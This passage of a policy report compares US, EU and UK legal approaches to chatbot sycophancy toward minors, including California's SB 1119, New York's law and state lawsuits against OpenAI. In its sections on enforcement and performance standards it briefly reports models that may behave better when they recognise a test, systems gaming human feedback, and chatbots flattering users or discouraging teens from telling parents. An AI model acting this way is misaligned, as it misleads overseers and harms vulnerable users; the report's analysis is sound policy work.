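The difference in the operator's duty matters most when the model changes. Suppose an operator switches to a successor that flatters more, as Gemini's 2.5 generation did. In New York, the operator could be liable from the first flattering reply to a minor, while in California liability depends on whether the operator did enough to prevent the flattery, for example by testing the successor and adding an instruction against empty praise. California's duty is easier to apply from one version to the next, but a prosecutor has to investigate what the operator did as well as what the chatbot wrote.

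### How "sycophantic" left California's bill

Before SB 1119 relied on praise, its June 25, 2026 version required measures against "excessively sycophantic" responses, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). A response was sycophantic if it validated the user's "preferences or desires" and its main purpose or effect was to optimize engagement. It was excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) shows that the April 28 version contained the same definitions.

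The second step came from California's consumer privacy law, which uses almost the same words to define a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Forty-two attorneys general had already made this connection in December 2025, when they wrote to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies that sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns.

This definition covered agreement as well as praise, so a model that stopped giving compliments could still have violated it. But a violation would have been hard to prove. If a chatbot told a child that quitting the swim team was a fine idea, the transcript would show the validation but not whether its main purpose or effect was to keep the child chatting. A prosecutor would have needed internal documents or usage data. Some sycophancy might also have fallen outside the definition, because it may come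 from training a model to be empathetic rather than to increase engagement.

Critics objected that the term was too narrow or too vague. In *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026), a letter on the introduced bill and its Assembly counterpart, the Children's Advocacy Institute objected that "sycophancy" covered excessive praise but left out false empathy. The institute saw the gravest danger in a chatbot that persuades a lonely child it is a friend, which it could do even while admitting that it isn't human. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the word pejorative and the definition subjective, and asked for a ban on "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the clause was too vague to comply with. The committee's staff suggested that the bill's author might clarify the definition.

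The Assembly amended the bill on August 17 and August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and passed it on August 31. The enacted text contains neither definition and does not use the word "sycophantic". It also imposes a lighter duty, requiring "reasonable measures to prevent" the listed outputs where earlier versions required "measures that prevent" them. The list grew to include romantic interest, claims of special understanding and emotional reliance, which partly meets what the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted.

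The committee analyses predate the change in wording, and the authors' statement on passage, *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, does not explain it. The statement names "excessive praise or flattery" among the harmful outputs and quotes Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, one of the authors, on months of negotiation with stakeholders. The enacted law keeps the phrase about impairing autonomy in its definition of a dark pattern. However, it prohibits dark patterns only in the design of safety features and controls, such as a parental setting that is hard to find, and not in what the chatbot writes.

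### Three exchanges with a 15-year-old

Three invented exchanges show where the laws differ. In the first, a 15-year-old submits an essay on *Animal Farm* that gets the plot wrong and makes no argument, and the chatbot calls it brilliant, college-level work. In the second, the essay is original and well argued, and the chatbot calls it excellent and explains why. In the third, the student plans to hitchhike alone overnight to visit a friend in another state. The chatbot offers no praise, but it says the plan is reasonable and suggests bringing a phone charger.

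| Exchange | New York | California, as enacted | California, June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavish praise for a weak essay | Prohibited | Covered | Covered only with proof about engagement and impaired choice |
| Deserved praise for a good essay | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Calm endorsement of hitchhiking | Depends on the meaning of "sycophancy" | Outside the list of outputs | Covered only with the same proof |

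Both enacted laws cover the first exchange, which is the kind legislators had in mind. The praise is flattery by any definition and out of proportion to the essay. Even so, an operator might not be liable under California's law if the reply occurred despite the sensible precautions it had taken.

New York's text doesn't limit flattery to insincere or excessive praise, which is the word's usual meaning, so it may not protect deserved praise. Sincerity is also a poor test for software. The clause on opinions covers "prompted or unprompted outputs framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions", so "I think this is excellent" may be unlawful however good the essay is, and so may "I don't find your second paragraph convincing". Read literally, the law restricts frank criticism along with flattery, and operators would have to rewrite both in an impersonal style.

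California's wording handles this exchange better because it requires comparing the praise with the work. But an operator worried about penalties may still prefer a model that rarely praises anyone, and a student who has written something good would then not be told so. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a small shift in this direction.

The hitchhiking plan is the most dangerous of the three exchanges and the one the laws cover least well. California's clause on flattery does not apply because the chatbot flattered no one. The list of things a chatbot may not encourage doesn't include hitchhiking, and the plan endangers the student rather than other people. The operator may still have to address the risk under its separate duty to assess and reduce foreseeable physical harm to children.

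In New York, whether a chatbot's calm approval of a teenager's plan counts as "sycophancy" depends on which meaning of the word a court adopts. The broad meaning that researchers use would cover it. Dictionary definitions are narrower. The dictionary cited by the Children's Advocacy Institute defines "sycophantic" as praising people in authority insincerely, usually to gain an advantage. That definition would not cover the reply, because the chatbot has praised no one and the teenager is not in authority. If courts adopt the dictionary meaning, "sycophancy" will add almost nothing to "flattery".

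The result would change if the student planned to skip meals for two weeks to make a wrestling weight, because both states' clauses on disordered eating would apply. New York's covers output that endorses or facilitates it, so "that sounds reasonable" would probably be enough. California's covers "encouraging" it, and an operator could argue that calm approval is not encouragement. For dangers the laws don't list, neither state has a clause that clearly covers approval without praise, even though the effects Cheng and colleagues measured did not depend on a warm tone.

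China's phrase would probably fit the hitchhiking reply best, since approving a dangerous plan caters to the person who proposed it. The word "excessively" also allows for deserved praise. But the phrase gives operators even less guidance than California's on where ordinary helpfulness ends.

### The case for naming a behavior

Naming a behavior tells companies what to look for. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) made this point by contrasting the bill's restrictions on advertising to children with California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, an earlier law on online services that children are likely to use. Courts have blocked parts of that law on free-speech and vagueness grounds. The committee thought the advertising restrictions avoided the vagueness problem because they were clear prohibitions and did not depend on a subjective judgment about what might be detrimental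 to a child. The business coalition's request for "specific, identifiable conduct" rests on the same idea.

The argument works less well for flattery than for advertising. People rarely disagree about whether a chatbot has shown an advertisement, but two teachers may disagree about how much praise an essay deserves, and a law can name flattery without settling that question. The request not to discourage breaks and the ban on claiming to be human are much closer to the advertising rule than the clause on praise is.

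When a law names a behavior, the state can also act before anyone has been hurt. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April coalition letter, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that prosecutors could sue "even in the absence of harm". For supporters, this is an advantage, since proving that a chatbot caused a particular injury is slow and uncertain. The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, sued the company, and the case settled. New York's attorney general can go to court when an operator is "about to engage in" a violation.

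Enforcement can also be simpler, because a saved conversation shows what the chatbot wrote. The Children's Advocacy Institute argues that a law works only if people can tell when someone has broken it, and that duties to assess risk are too flexible for that. It also warns that models may recognize an assessment and behave better during it. A prosecutor who relies on real conversations at least partly avoids this problem. Saved conversations are most useful in New York, where the output itself may be the violation. They are less useful in California, which requires only reasonable measures, because they do not show on their own what the operator did to prevent the output.

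### Vagueness

Under American constitutional law, a statute can be invalid if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a version of this objection in its April letter, before turning to sycophancy. It argued that many of the bill's restrictions lacked clear standards for live conversation. The ban on trying to "diagnose or treat" a child, for example, did not distinguish harmful conduct from general wellness suggestions. The coalition warned that the uncertainty might discourage companies from deploying such tools at all.

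Governor Gavin Newsom had a similar worry in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviors. He wrote that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of these products. Almost any language model can produce almost any output under some prompt, so a capability test is very hard to pass. New York's "at any point" wording raises a milder form of the same difficulty, because it depends on what the chatbot does rather than what it could do. An operator that can't guarantee zero flattery may still decide that excluding minors is safest.

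California's final wording addresses part of the vagueness objection. An operator that has taken reasonable measures doesn't have to judge every compliment correctly, and "disproportionate to the context" at least lets a court compare the praise with its context. New York's clause has neither feature, so the objection is much stronger there. The attorney general could reduce the problem by issuing rules that explain the terms.

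Naming a harm instead of a behavior would not remove the difficulty. The same coalition described "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological and emotional harm to a reasonable child" as incredibly difficult to interpret, because children differ so much in age and resilience. A more precise rule would give operators better notice, but it would also become outdated more easily as models change. Operators dislike the uncertainty of the word "sycophancy" in New York's law, but much of that uncertainty might also allow the law to cover forms of sycophancy that don't exist yet.

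### Free speech and the charge of scapegoating

The American Innovators Network also argued that a ban on excessive sycophancy would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. The dispute depends partly on whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the state may restrict an AI that operates on its own. They cited the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that AI has no speech rights of its own, although restricting it may violate people's rights. They also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she suggested that First Amendment protection weakens as a system's choices become less connected to a human's.

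On this view, a model's flattery has little free-speech protection because no person chose the words. The staff noted that a Florida judge had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defense in the Setzer case. They also acknowledged the counterargument from the law professor Eugene Volokh and colleagues that a model's output may carry the ideas of people who carefully shape it to express their views.

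That counterargument creates a problem for laws on chatbot behavior. Penalizing an operator for flattery is fair only if the operator can control it, and a short standing instruction can reduce sycophancy sharply. But the more closely an operator controls a chatbot's manner, the more the result looks like the operator's own expression. A company that chooses an encouraging voice for its tutoring chatbot has a better free-speech argument than one whose model picked up flattery by accident in training, even though the first company acted more deliberately.

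The staff also defended SB 1119 by arguing that it generally targets abhorrent content that a human adult would probably be liable for saying to a child. This argument is persuasive for encouraging suicide or sexual conversation, but not for praise, because an adult who tells a child that a weak essay is brilliant has done nothing unlawful. The Senate Judiciary Committee did not supply a defense of the flattery clause either, since its First Amendment discussion dealt with notices and advertising. The clause therefore became law with less constitutional justification on record than the clauses around it. Because both states' laws are severable, a court could strike it down and leave the others in force.

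The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, has accused lawmakers of scapegoating. On flattery, the record in California gives this accusation some support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed eight cases of suicide, self-harm or violence in which a chatbot allegedly played a part. Most of the allegations concern encouragement, instructions or planning. Praise is prominent in one case, in which ChatGPT allegedly called a suicidal 23-year-old a hero and complimented his suicide note. A clause against encouraging suicide would cover such a reply if the user were a child.

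The committee also overstated the research by applying Cheng and colleagues' 49 percent figure only to "deceptive, harmful, or illegal behavior". The researchers' experiments are still evidence of harm that a ban on encouraging suicide would not address. That evidence supports a rule against unwarranted validation more than a rule against praise, and it comes from adults.

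## Outcome-based rules: prohibiting a harm

A legislature worried about the hitchhiking reply could prohibit services from endangering children instead of prohibiting particular wording. The rule would apply equally whether the chatbot had flattered the student or calmly agreed. A court would decide whether the service had exposed a child to serious injury. The rule would also cover next year's model, even if that model caused the danger in a way no legislator had imagined.

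*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) traces outcome-based rules to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make a house's walls solid but let them choose the method.

### Limits that a regulator can measure

Scholars of regulation call an outcome-based rule a performance standard. Coglianese and Nash summarize a workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies stressed how much these standards differ in precision. A rule might require railroads to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can enforce the three-foot rule with a tape measure, but the fire-hazard rule calls for judgment, which some companies dislike because they can't predict what the inspector will decide.

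Participants thought performance standards could accommodate new technologies and new hazards better than rules that prescribe a technology, which is the main reason to consider them for chatbots. Many agreed that the standards work well when regulators can measure and verify actual performance, as with a monitor on a smokestack. But for rare disasters such as a reactor meltdown, regulators have to rely on predictions, and companies tend to interpret their own predictions generously, which one participant called "legitimate self-delusion".

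Regulators can measure a factory's emissions at the smokestack, but they have no comparable way to measure the harm a chatbot does. Suicides are rare relative to the number of users, and misplaced confidence may be common, but no instrument records it. A limit of one chatbot-related suicide per ten million users would be grotesque and also unworkable, because someone would have to decide for every death whether the chatbot had contributed. A legislature that wanted a numerical limit would have to apply it to a proxy, such as how often a model endorses dangerous plans in a test, and that limit would have the same weaknesses as other rules about behavior.

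Measured limits also encourage evasion. Legal scholar Cary Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with cars that met the limit in tests but exceeded it on the road. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may likewise comply only in tests, even if nobody at the company planned to cheat.

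Companies can also meet the target in a way that harms something the regulator forgot to include. US regulators once required child-resistant containers for medicines, and companies complied. But many adults struggled to open the new bottles and then left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. A rule that penalized operators for every suicide preceded by a chatbot conversation could fail in the same way. The easiest way to comply would be to end any conversation in which a user mentions suicide, which would leave some users with nobody to talk to.

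There is little evidence that outcome-based rules outperform other kinds. Coglianese and Nash searched for a systematic comparison and found none. Fourteen years later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese still described the case for outcome-based rules as largely theoretical and conjectural.

### Broad bans on harm

Like the fire-hazard rule, the main consumer laws that might apply to a sycophantic chatbot set no numerical limit. However, none of them prohibits harm as such. Each adds a condition, which often determines whether the law applies.

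| Rule | What an authority has to show | Main obstacle with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| US FTC Act, unfair practices | Actual or likely substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Emotional harm alone rarely counts |
| US FTC Act, deceptive practices | A claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material | Fits marketing better than conversation |
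| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general clause | A lack of professional diligence that distorts, or is likely to distort, consumers' economic behavior | The effect must concern an economic decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that distorts behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Needs a technique as well as a harm |
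| UK Consumer Duty | A financial firm's failure to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | Covers only financial services |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, uses a three-part test for unfairness that Congress wrote into statute in 1994. Sycophancy probably satisfies the part about avoidability, because users can't easily avoid a bias they can't see. Substantial injury is harder to show. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, and an unwarranted risk to health or safety can make a practice unfair, but emotional impact ordinarily won't.

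The FTC's test for deception comes from a 1983 policy statement. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured or that the company meant to mislead. If a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers and it isn't, the advertisement can be unlawful before any teenager is hurt. But this protection depends on what the company promises. If the company withdrew the claim without changing the chatbot, the case against its future conduct would be weaker.

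Most states have similar statutes. Florida's statute directs courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so these tests matter even when the FTC takes no action.

The EU's directive, adopted in 2005, combines a general clause with a blacklist of practices that are always unlawful. The list gives companies certainty, and regulators can use the clause against practices that nobody listed. One blacklisted practice is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely user not to cancel because it would "die" does something very similar, but it isn't the trader and has no livelihood, so that item probably wouldn't apply. The general clause might, since canceling a subscription is an economic decision. The directive also has more specific rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and it takes account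 of consumers who are especially vulnerable because of their age or credulity.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting a person's behavior. The prohibition covers more than economic decisions, but it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

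Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, all of these conditions must be met. The guidelines count psychological harm and give the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it. They also recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, including by gaming human feedback. Sycophancy arises in a similar way, but it remains uncertain whether ordinary agreeableness is "purposefully manipulative".

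The hitchhiking reply would probably fall outside both EU rules. A trip to see a friend is not an economic decision under the directive, and "that sounds reasonable" is hard to describe as a manipulative technique. Like a ban on flattery, a rule that seems to prohibit harm can therefore fail to cover a harmful reply because the reply doesn't match the conduct the rule describes.

The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023 for products on sale, comes closest to a plain duty about outcomes. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, help customers pursue their financial objectives, and monitor the results customers get. A bank that replaced the model behind its assistant would still have the same duty. If the new model's replies endorsed every customer's plan to borrow more, the bank's monitoring should reveal it. The rules do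 not cover general chatbots outside financial services.

The European Commission plans to update EU consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act, which would address dark patterns and addictive design, among other things. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which often takes more than a year, so regulators will rely on the 2005 directive for some time.

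### The attorneys general and OpenAI

In the United States, state attorneys general have been testing whether old laws cover sycophancy. In December 2025 they sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and Replika. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), the letter cited five incidents involving deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old and the killing of an 83-year-old woman by her son, who then killed himself. In the copy posted by the Iowa Attorney General, the signatories wrote that sycophantic and delusional outputs had harmed both vulnerable people and "people without prior vulnerabilities".

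According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, the attorneys general called the outputs dark patterns and so placed them under existing duties to warn users of risks, avoid selling defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices and protect children's privacy online. The attorneys general added that some conversations might break criminal law or amount to unlicensed mental health advice. None of these laws mentions sycophancy, and most are older than chatbots.

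The attorneys general's requests were much more specific. They wanted commitments by January 16, 2026 to safety tests, staff training, recall procedures, permanent on-screen warnings, named executives responsible for the outputs, and independent audits. A company can't tell from a ban on unfair practices which of these steps is enough, so the attorneys general listed procedures.

The letter was a warning and did not determine whether any law had been broken. Reuters' *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (2025) reported only that the outputs "could be violating" state laws. Kentucky then sued Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1.

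The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and of creating a public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state uses OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's sycophancy as evidence. The state also cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio shows little by itself, since the correct answer to many users' questions is yes.

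On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), all eight allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot. Arizona could sue under a consumer law that doesn't list encouragement of secrecy, whereas New York had to add it to its list of unsafe features.

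The states want civil penalties, damages and orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that these models are aligned with human values. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and would prefer policies that cover the whole industry.

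All of these are allegations. The eight suits were only seven weeks old at the start of December. Florida's case is older, but its main reported ruling was a federal judge's decision in September about which court should hear it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Whether a sycophantic reply is an unfair or deceptive practice is still an open question.

In private suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a later filing, it argues that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A federal judge in the Setzer case let product-liability claims against Character.AI go forward in May 2025, but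 the case settled before a higher court reviewed the ruling. The states' consumer protection claims depend less on whether a chatbot is a product, because those statutes cover services as well as goods.

### Whether the harm stays constant

The argument for outcome-based rules assumes that harms stay the same as models change. This is plainly true of the gravest harms. A statute against causing a child's death, for example, will not need a new definition of death when a new model is released.

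This is less true of harms that depend on how people use the technology. Florida's complaint includes lost critical thinking skills and addiction to a tool that "feigns human compassion", neither of which would have appeared in a list of chatbot harms from 2020. The eight states' suits also include AI agents that allegedly hacked other companies. A rule against "substantial injury" can cover such harms without amendment, but only if a court agrees that they are injuries.

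Broad wording also lets one case cover many models. Florida's complaint lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, the o-series and the GPT-5 family as successive releases of one product, ChatGPT. The state doesn't need a new legal theory for each model, though it still needs evidence about how each one behaved.

### Whether anyone can observe it

Regulators learn about deaths and hospital admissions, but they are unlikely to learn about a student who stops revising essays or a person who never apologizes to a friend. Cheng and colleagues measured an effect like the second in experiments, but someone who lost a friendship that way would not know to complain about a chatbot. A law that applies only after visible injury will mostly address extreme cases and may miss the more common harm.

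Delay makes this worse. If a 13-year-old comes to rely on a chatbot for comfort and has trouble forming friendships at 18, the model will have been gone for years and the conversations may have been deleted. Proving what happened would be very hard, even if everyone agreed it was harmful.

There are good replies to this objection. The FTC's test covers practices that are likely to cause injury, so the agency doesn't have to wait for victims. The AI Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. Controlled experiments can detect effects that no individual user would notice, and if a small loss of judgment affected millions of people, the FTC could in principle consider the combined harm.

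In practice, the emotional-harm limit and the comparison with benefits would both make these laws harder to apply to diffuse harm. OpenAI could cite Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that advice from an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. A regulator could answer that it is challenging only the flattery, and that the benefit would remain without it. OpenAI could then argue that correcting the flattery might produce "wet blanket" responses. The laws can therefore cover diffuse harm, but applying them would involve a long and expensive argument.

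### Tracing harm to the product

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), found little evidence of general, population-level causal links between design features and emotional harm, but growing evidence that chatbot use and such harm are correlated. It also cites more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbots that the *New York Times* documented within a year.

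Case counts can't show whether chatbots cause harm, because so many people use them. JCOTS cites a survey in which 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots. At that rate, most teenagers who come to any kind of harm will have used one, whether or not it contributed. People may also turn to chatbots because they are already unwell, which would produce a correlation between chatbot use and distress even if chatbots were harmless.

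An individual conversation can provide stronger evidence. If a chatbot gave a suicidal person instructions and the person followed them, a court doesn't need a population study to conclude that the reply mattered, though it still has to weigh illness, family circumstances and the rest of the person's life. Conversations that only validated someone's outlook for months are much harder to assess, and sycophancy is most likely to be the problem in those conversations.

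The proof required depends on who sues. A bereaved family generally has to show that the product caused a particular death, while a state enforcing a consumer protection law can often win by proving that a practice was likely to mislead or injure people. State suits are therefore a better test of outcome-based rules than private ones, although a state could win without settling the scientific question.

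Responsibility for a harm can be unclear even when its cause is known. Fox Rothschild warns that a company using another firm's chatbot may be liable as the consumer-facing deployer. If a tutoring service's chatbot becomes dangerously agreeable after a model switch, the service can blame the new model, and the developer can blame the service's instructions. Even when a rule bans the result, a court still has to decide whose conduct produced it.

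JCOTS concluded that Virginia should legislate without waiting for the science to mature, because the extreme harms are serious and companies hold much of the data that researchers need. It recommended mitigating extreme harms for all users, targeting design features, and requiring transparency. A ban on harm alone would not give researchers that data, except where a lawsuit forced a company to disclose its records.

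### Whether liability arrives in time

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. In November, seven private suits alleged that the company had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Florida sued more than three months after ChatGPT stopped offering GPT-4o.

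The state cases may take much longer. In 2023, attorneys general sued Meta over harm to young users, and the Associated Press reports that Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion in August 2026. If the suits against OpenAI took as long, they would end in the summer of 2029, when few of the models now on sale are likely to be available.

Delay also lets the company argue that it has already fixed the problem. The Associated Press notes that all the allegations in the eight suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended. A court can still penalize past conduct, but it needs evidence about the current product to decide what OpenAI must do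 next.

Courts can sometimes act sooner. On September 28, Florida asked for an emergency order against OpenAI (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). The threat of liability can also change behavior before any ruling. Bloomberg Government found that some chatbot companies had already begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations. OpenAI's teenage version appeared two months after Florida's suit, but the company was also facing new legislation and public criticism, so the suit may not have caused it.

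*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, presents the case as proof that no law has an exemption for AI. The main advantage of broad bans on harm is that they were already in force when chatbots arrived, so a state could sue sooner than if it had to draft a statute first.

If the states won, they would face another difficulty, because a court order usually has to be more precise than the law behind it. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain "reasonable" data security. The court held that the order was too vague to enforce because it didn't specify what the company had to do or stop doing. An order prohibiting OpenAI from harming its users would probably meet the same objection. The states would need to name practices, such as validating a user's delusions or discouraging a teenager from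 talking to a parent, and those descriptions could become outdated, as a statute's can. A judge can modify an order without waiting for a legislature, but someone first has to notice that a new model is causing harm in a way the order doesn't cover.

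## Process-based rules: requiring assessment and mitigation

A process-based rule makes the company responsible for noticing when a new model harms people in a way that no statute or court order describes. It requires steps such as assessing risks, reducing them and keeping records, but lets the company choose most of the safeguards. None of these steps refers to a particular model, so supporters expect the rules to outlast many generations of models.

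### Rules for how a company plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work they regulate. A rule can prescribe what the company does, for example by naming the equipment it must install. It can limit results, as outcome-based rules do. Or it can govern planning by requiring the company to look for its own hazards and write procedures to control them, which the paper calls management-based regulation.

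One example of a process-based rule is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), which US regulators adopted because inspectors couldn't detect microbes by looking at and smelling meat. A meat plant has to list what could contaminate its product at each step and identify the points where it can control each hazard. It then sets a limit for each point, such as a cooking temperature, and plans what to do if a batch misses the limit. Inspectors check the plan and the plant's records.

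Regulators can sensibly prescribe conduct when companies are alike and their technology is stable, and they can limit results when results are easy to measure. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules when neither condition holds. Chatbots fit that description well because much of the harm they do is hard to measure, and a homework helper and a companion need different safeguards, which may change with the next model.

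Companies may not want to plan, however, and Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show why. Planning costs *Cₚ*. Carrying out the plan brings a net payoff *M*, which the company learns only after planning. Without regulation, the company plans only if it expects the payoff to exceed the cost, *E(M) > Cₚ*, and carries out the plan only if *M > 0*. A regulator can add an expected penalty *P₁* for failing to plan and another, *P₂*, for planning but not following through. A company that has planned will then follow through if

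*M > −P₂*

In other words, it accepts a loss that is smaller than the penalty it expects.

Coglianese and Lazer consider the most common case to be a company that would neither plan nor follow through on its own. A law would then have to enforce both planning and follow-through. Sycophancy probably fits this case, because testing for it costs money and fixing it may remove replies that users rate highly.

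Enforcing only the second stage can discourage companies from planning. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal $1 million in savings, so its expected payoff is $100,000. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a problem the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix, the expected payoff drops to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not planning.

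### The UK Online Safety Act, step by step

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies this approach to internet services. As the law firm Bates Wells summarizes it, user-to-user services and search engines must identify, mitigate and manage the risk from illegal content and from content harmful to children.

An app on which people design chatbot characters and share them with other users is a user-to-user service. The company that runs it must first assess how likely users are to encounter illegal content, such as a character that encourages suicide, and how much harm that content could do. It must consult risk profiles published by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and keep a written record of the assessment. In a November 2024 letter about generative AI, Ofcom gave companies until mid-March 2025 to complete this assessment. If children are likely to use the app, the company must also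 assess legal material that could harm them.

The safety duties then require the company to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious illegal content, reduce the risks it found, and quickly remove illegal content it learns about. The Act leaves the details to Ofcom, which recommends specific measures in codes of practice.

The law treats a company that adopts the recommended measures as having met the duty. A company may choose other measures, but must then record them and explain how they meet the duty. Protecting companies that follow the code gives them much more certainty than the word "proportionate" does. It also weakens the link between assessment and mitigation, because a company that follows the code may be able to discover a risk the code doesn't address, do nothing about it and still be protected.

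The protection is therefore only as good as the current code. Ofcom can revise a code without a new Act. It announced stronger measures on November 16 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

### The chatbots the Act missed

The Act covers a chatbot only if it is a type of service the Act regulates. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that interacts only one-to-one with users, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Many companion chatbots meet all three conditions. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act does cover AI-generated material once someone posts it on a user-to-user service. The Act may therefore cover a dangerous reply when a teenager posts a screenshot of it, but not when the chatbot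 first sends it.

The gap became a political problem in early 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Ofcom investigated the social network X, where such images circulated, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. A risk assessment would have suited Grok's app, but Parliament had written the list of covered services with social media and search engines in mind.

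In February, the UK government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole". MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026) describes a joint statement in which 31 organizations and individuals argued that the government's plan missed harms beyond illegal content. They backed an amendment by Baroness Beeban Kidron that would have made deploying an unsafe chatbot a crime. The government instead proposed a power to extend the Act. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the minister Sarah Jones says that chatbots such as Grok will have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement. The bill became law on April 29, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

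The power imposes no duties until ministers use it. On December 8, DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) opened a consultation on which services to cover, including image generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, and what to require of them. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The consultation will end almost a year after the promise to move fast, about as long as some model versions last.

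Some of the Act's duties will also need rethinking for chatbots. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists content reporting and removal among the duties chatbot companies would take on. Removal protects everyone who hasn't yet seen a social media post, but it does much less for a chatbot's reply, because the only person the reply was written for has usually read it.

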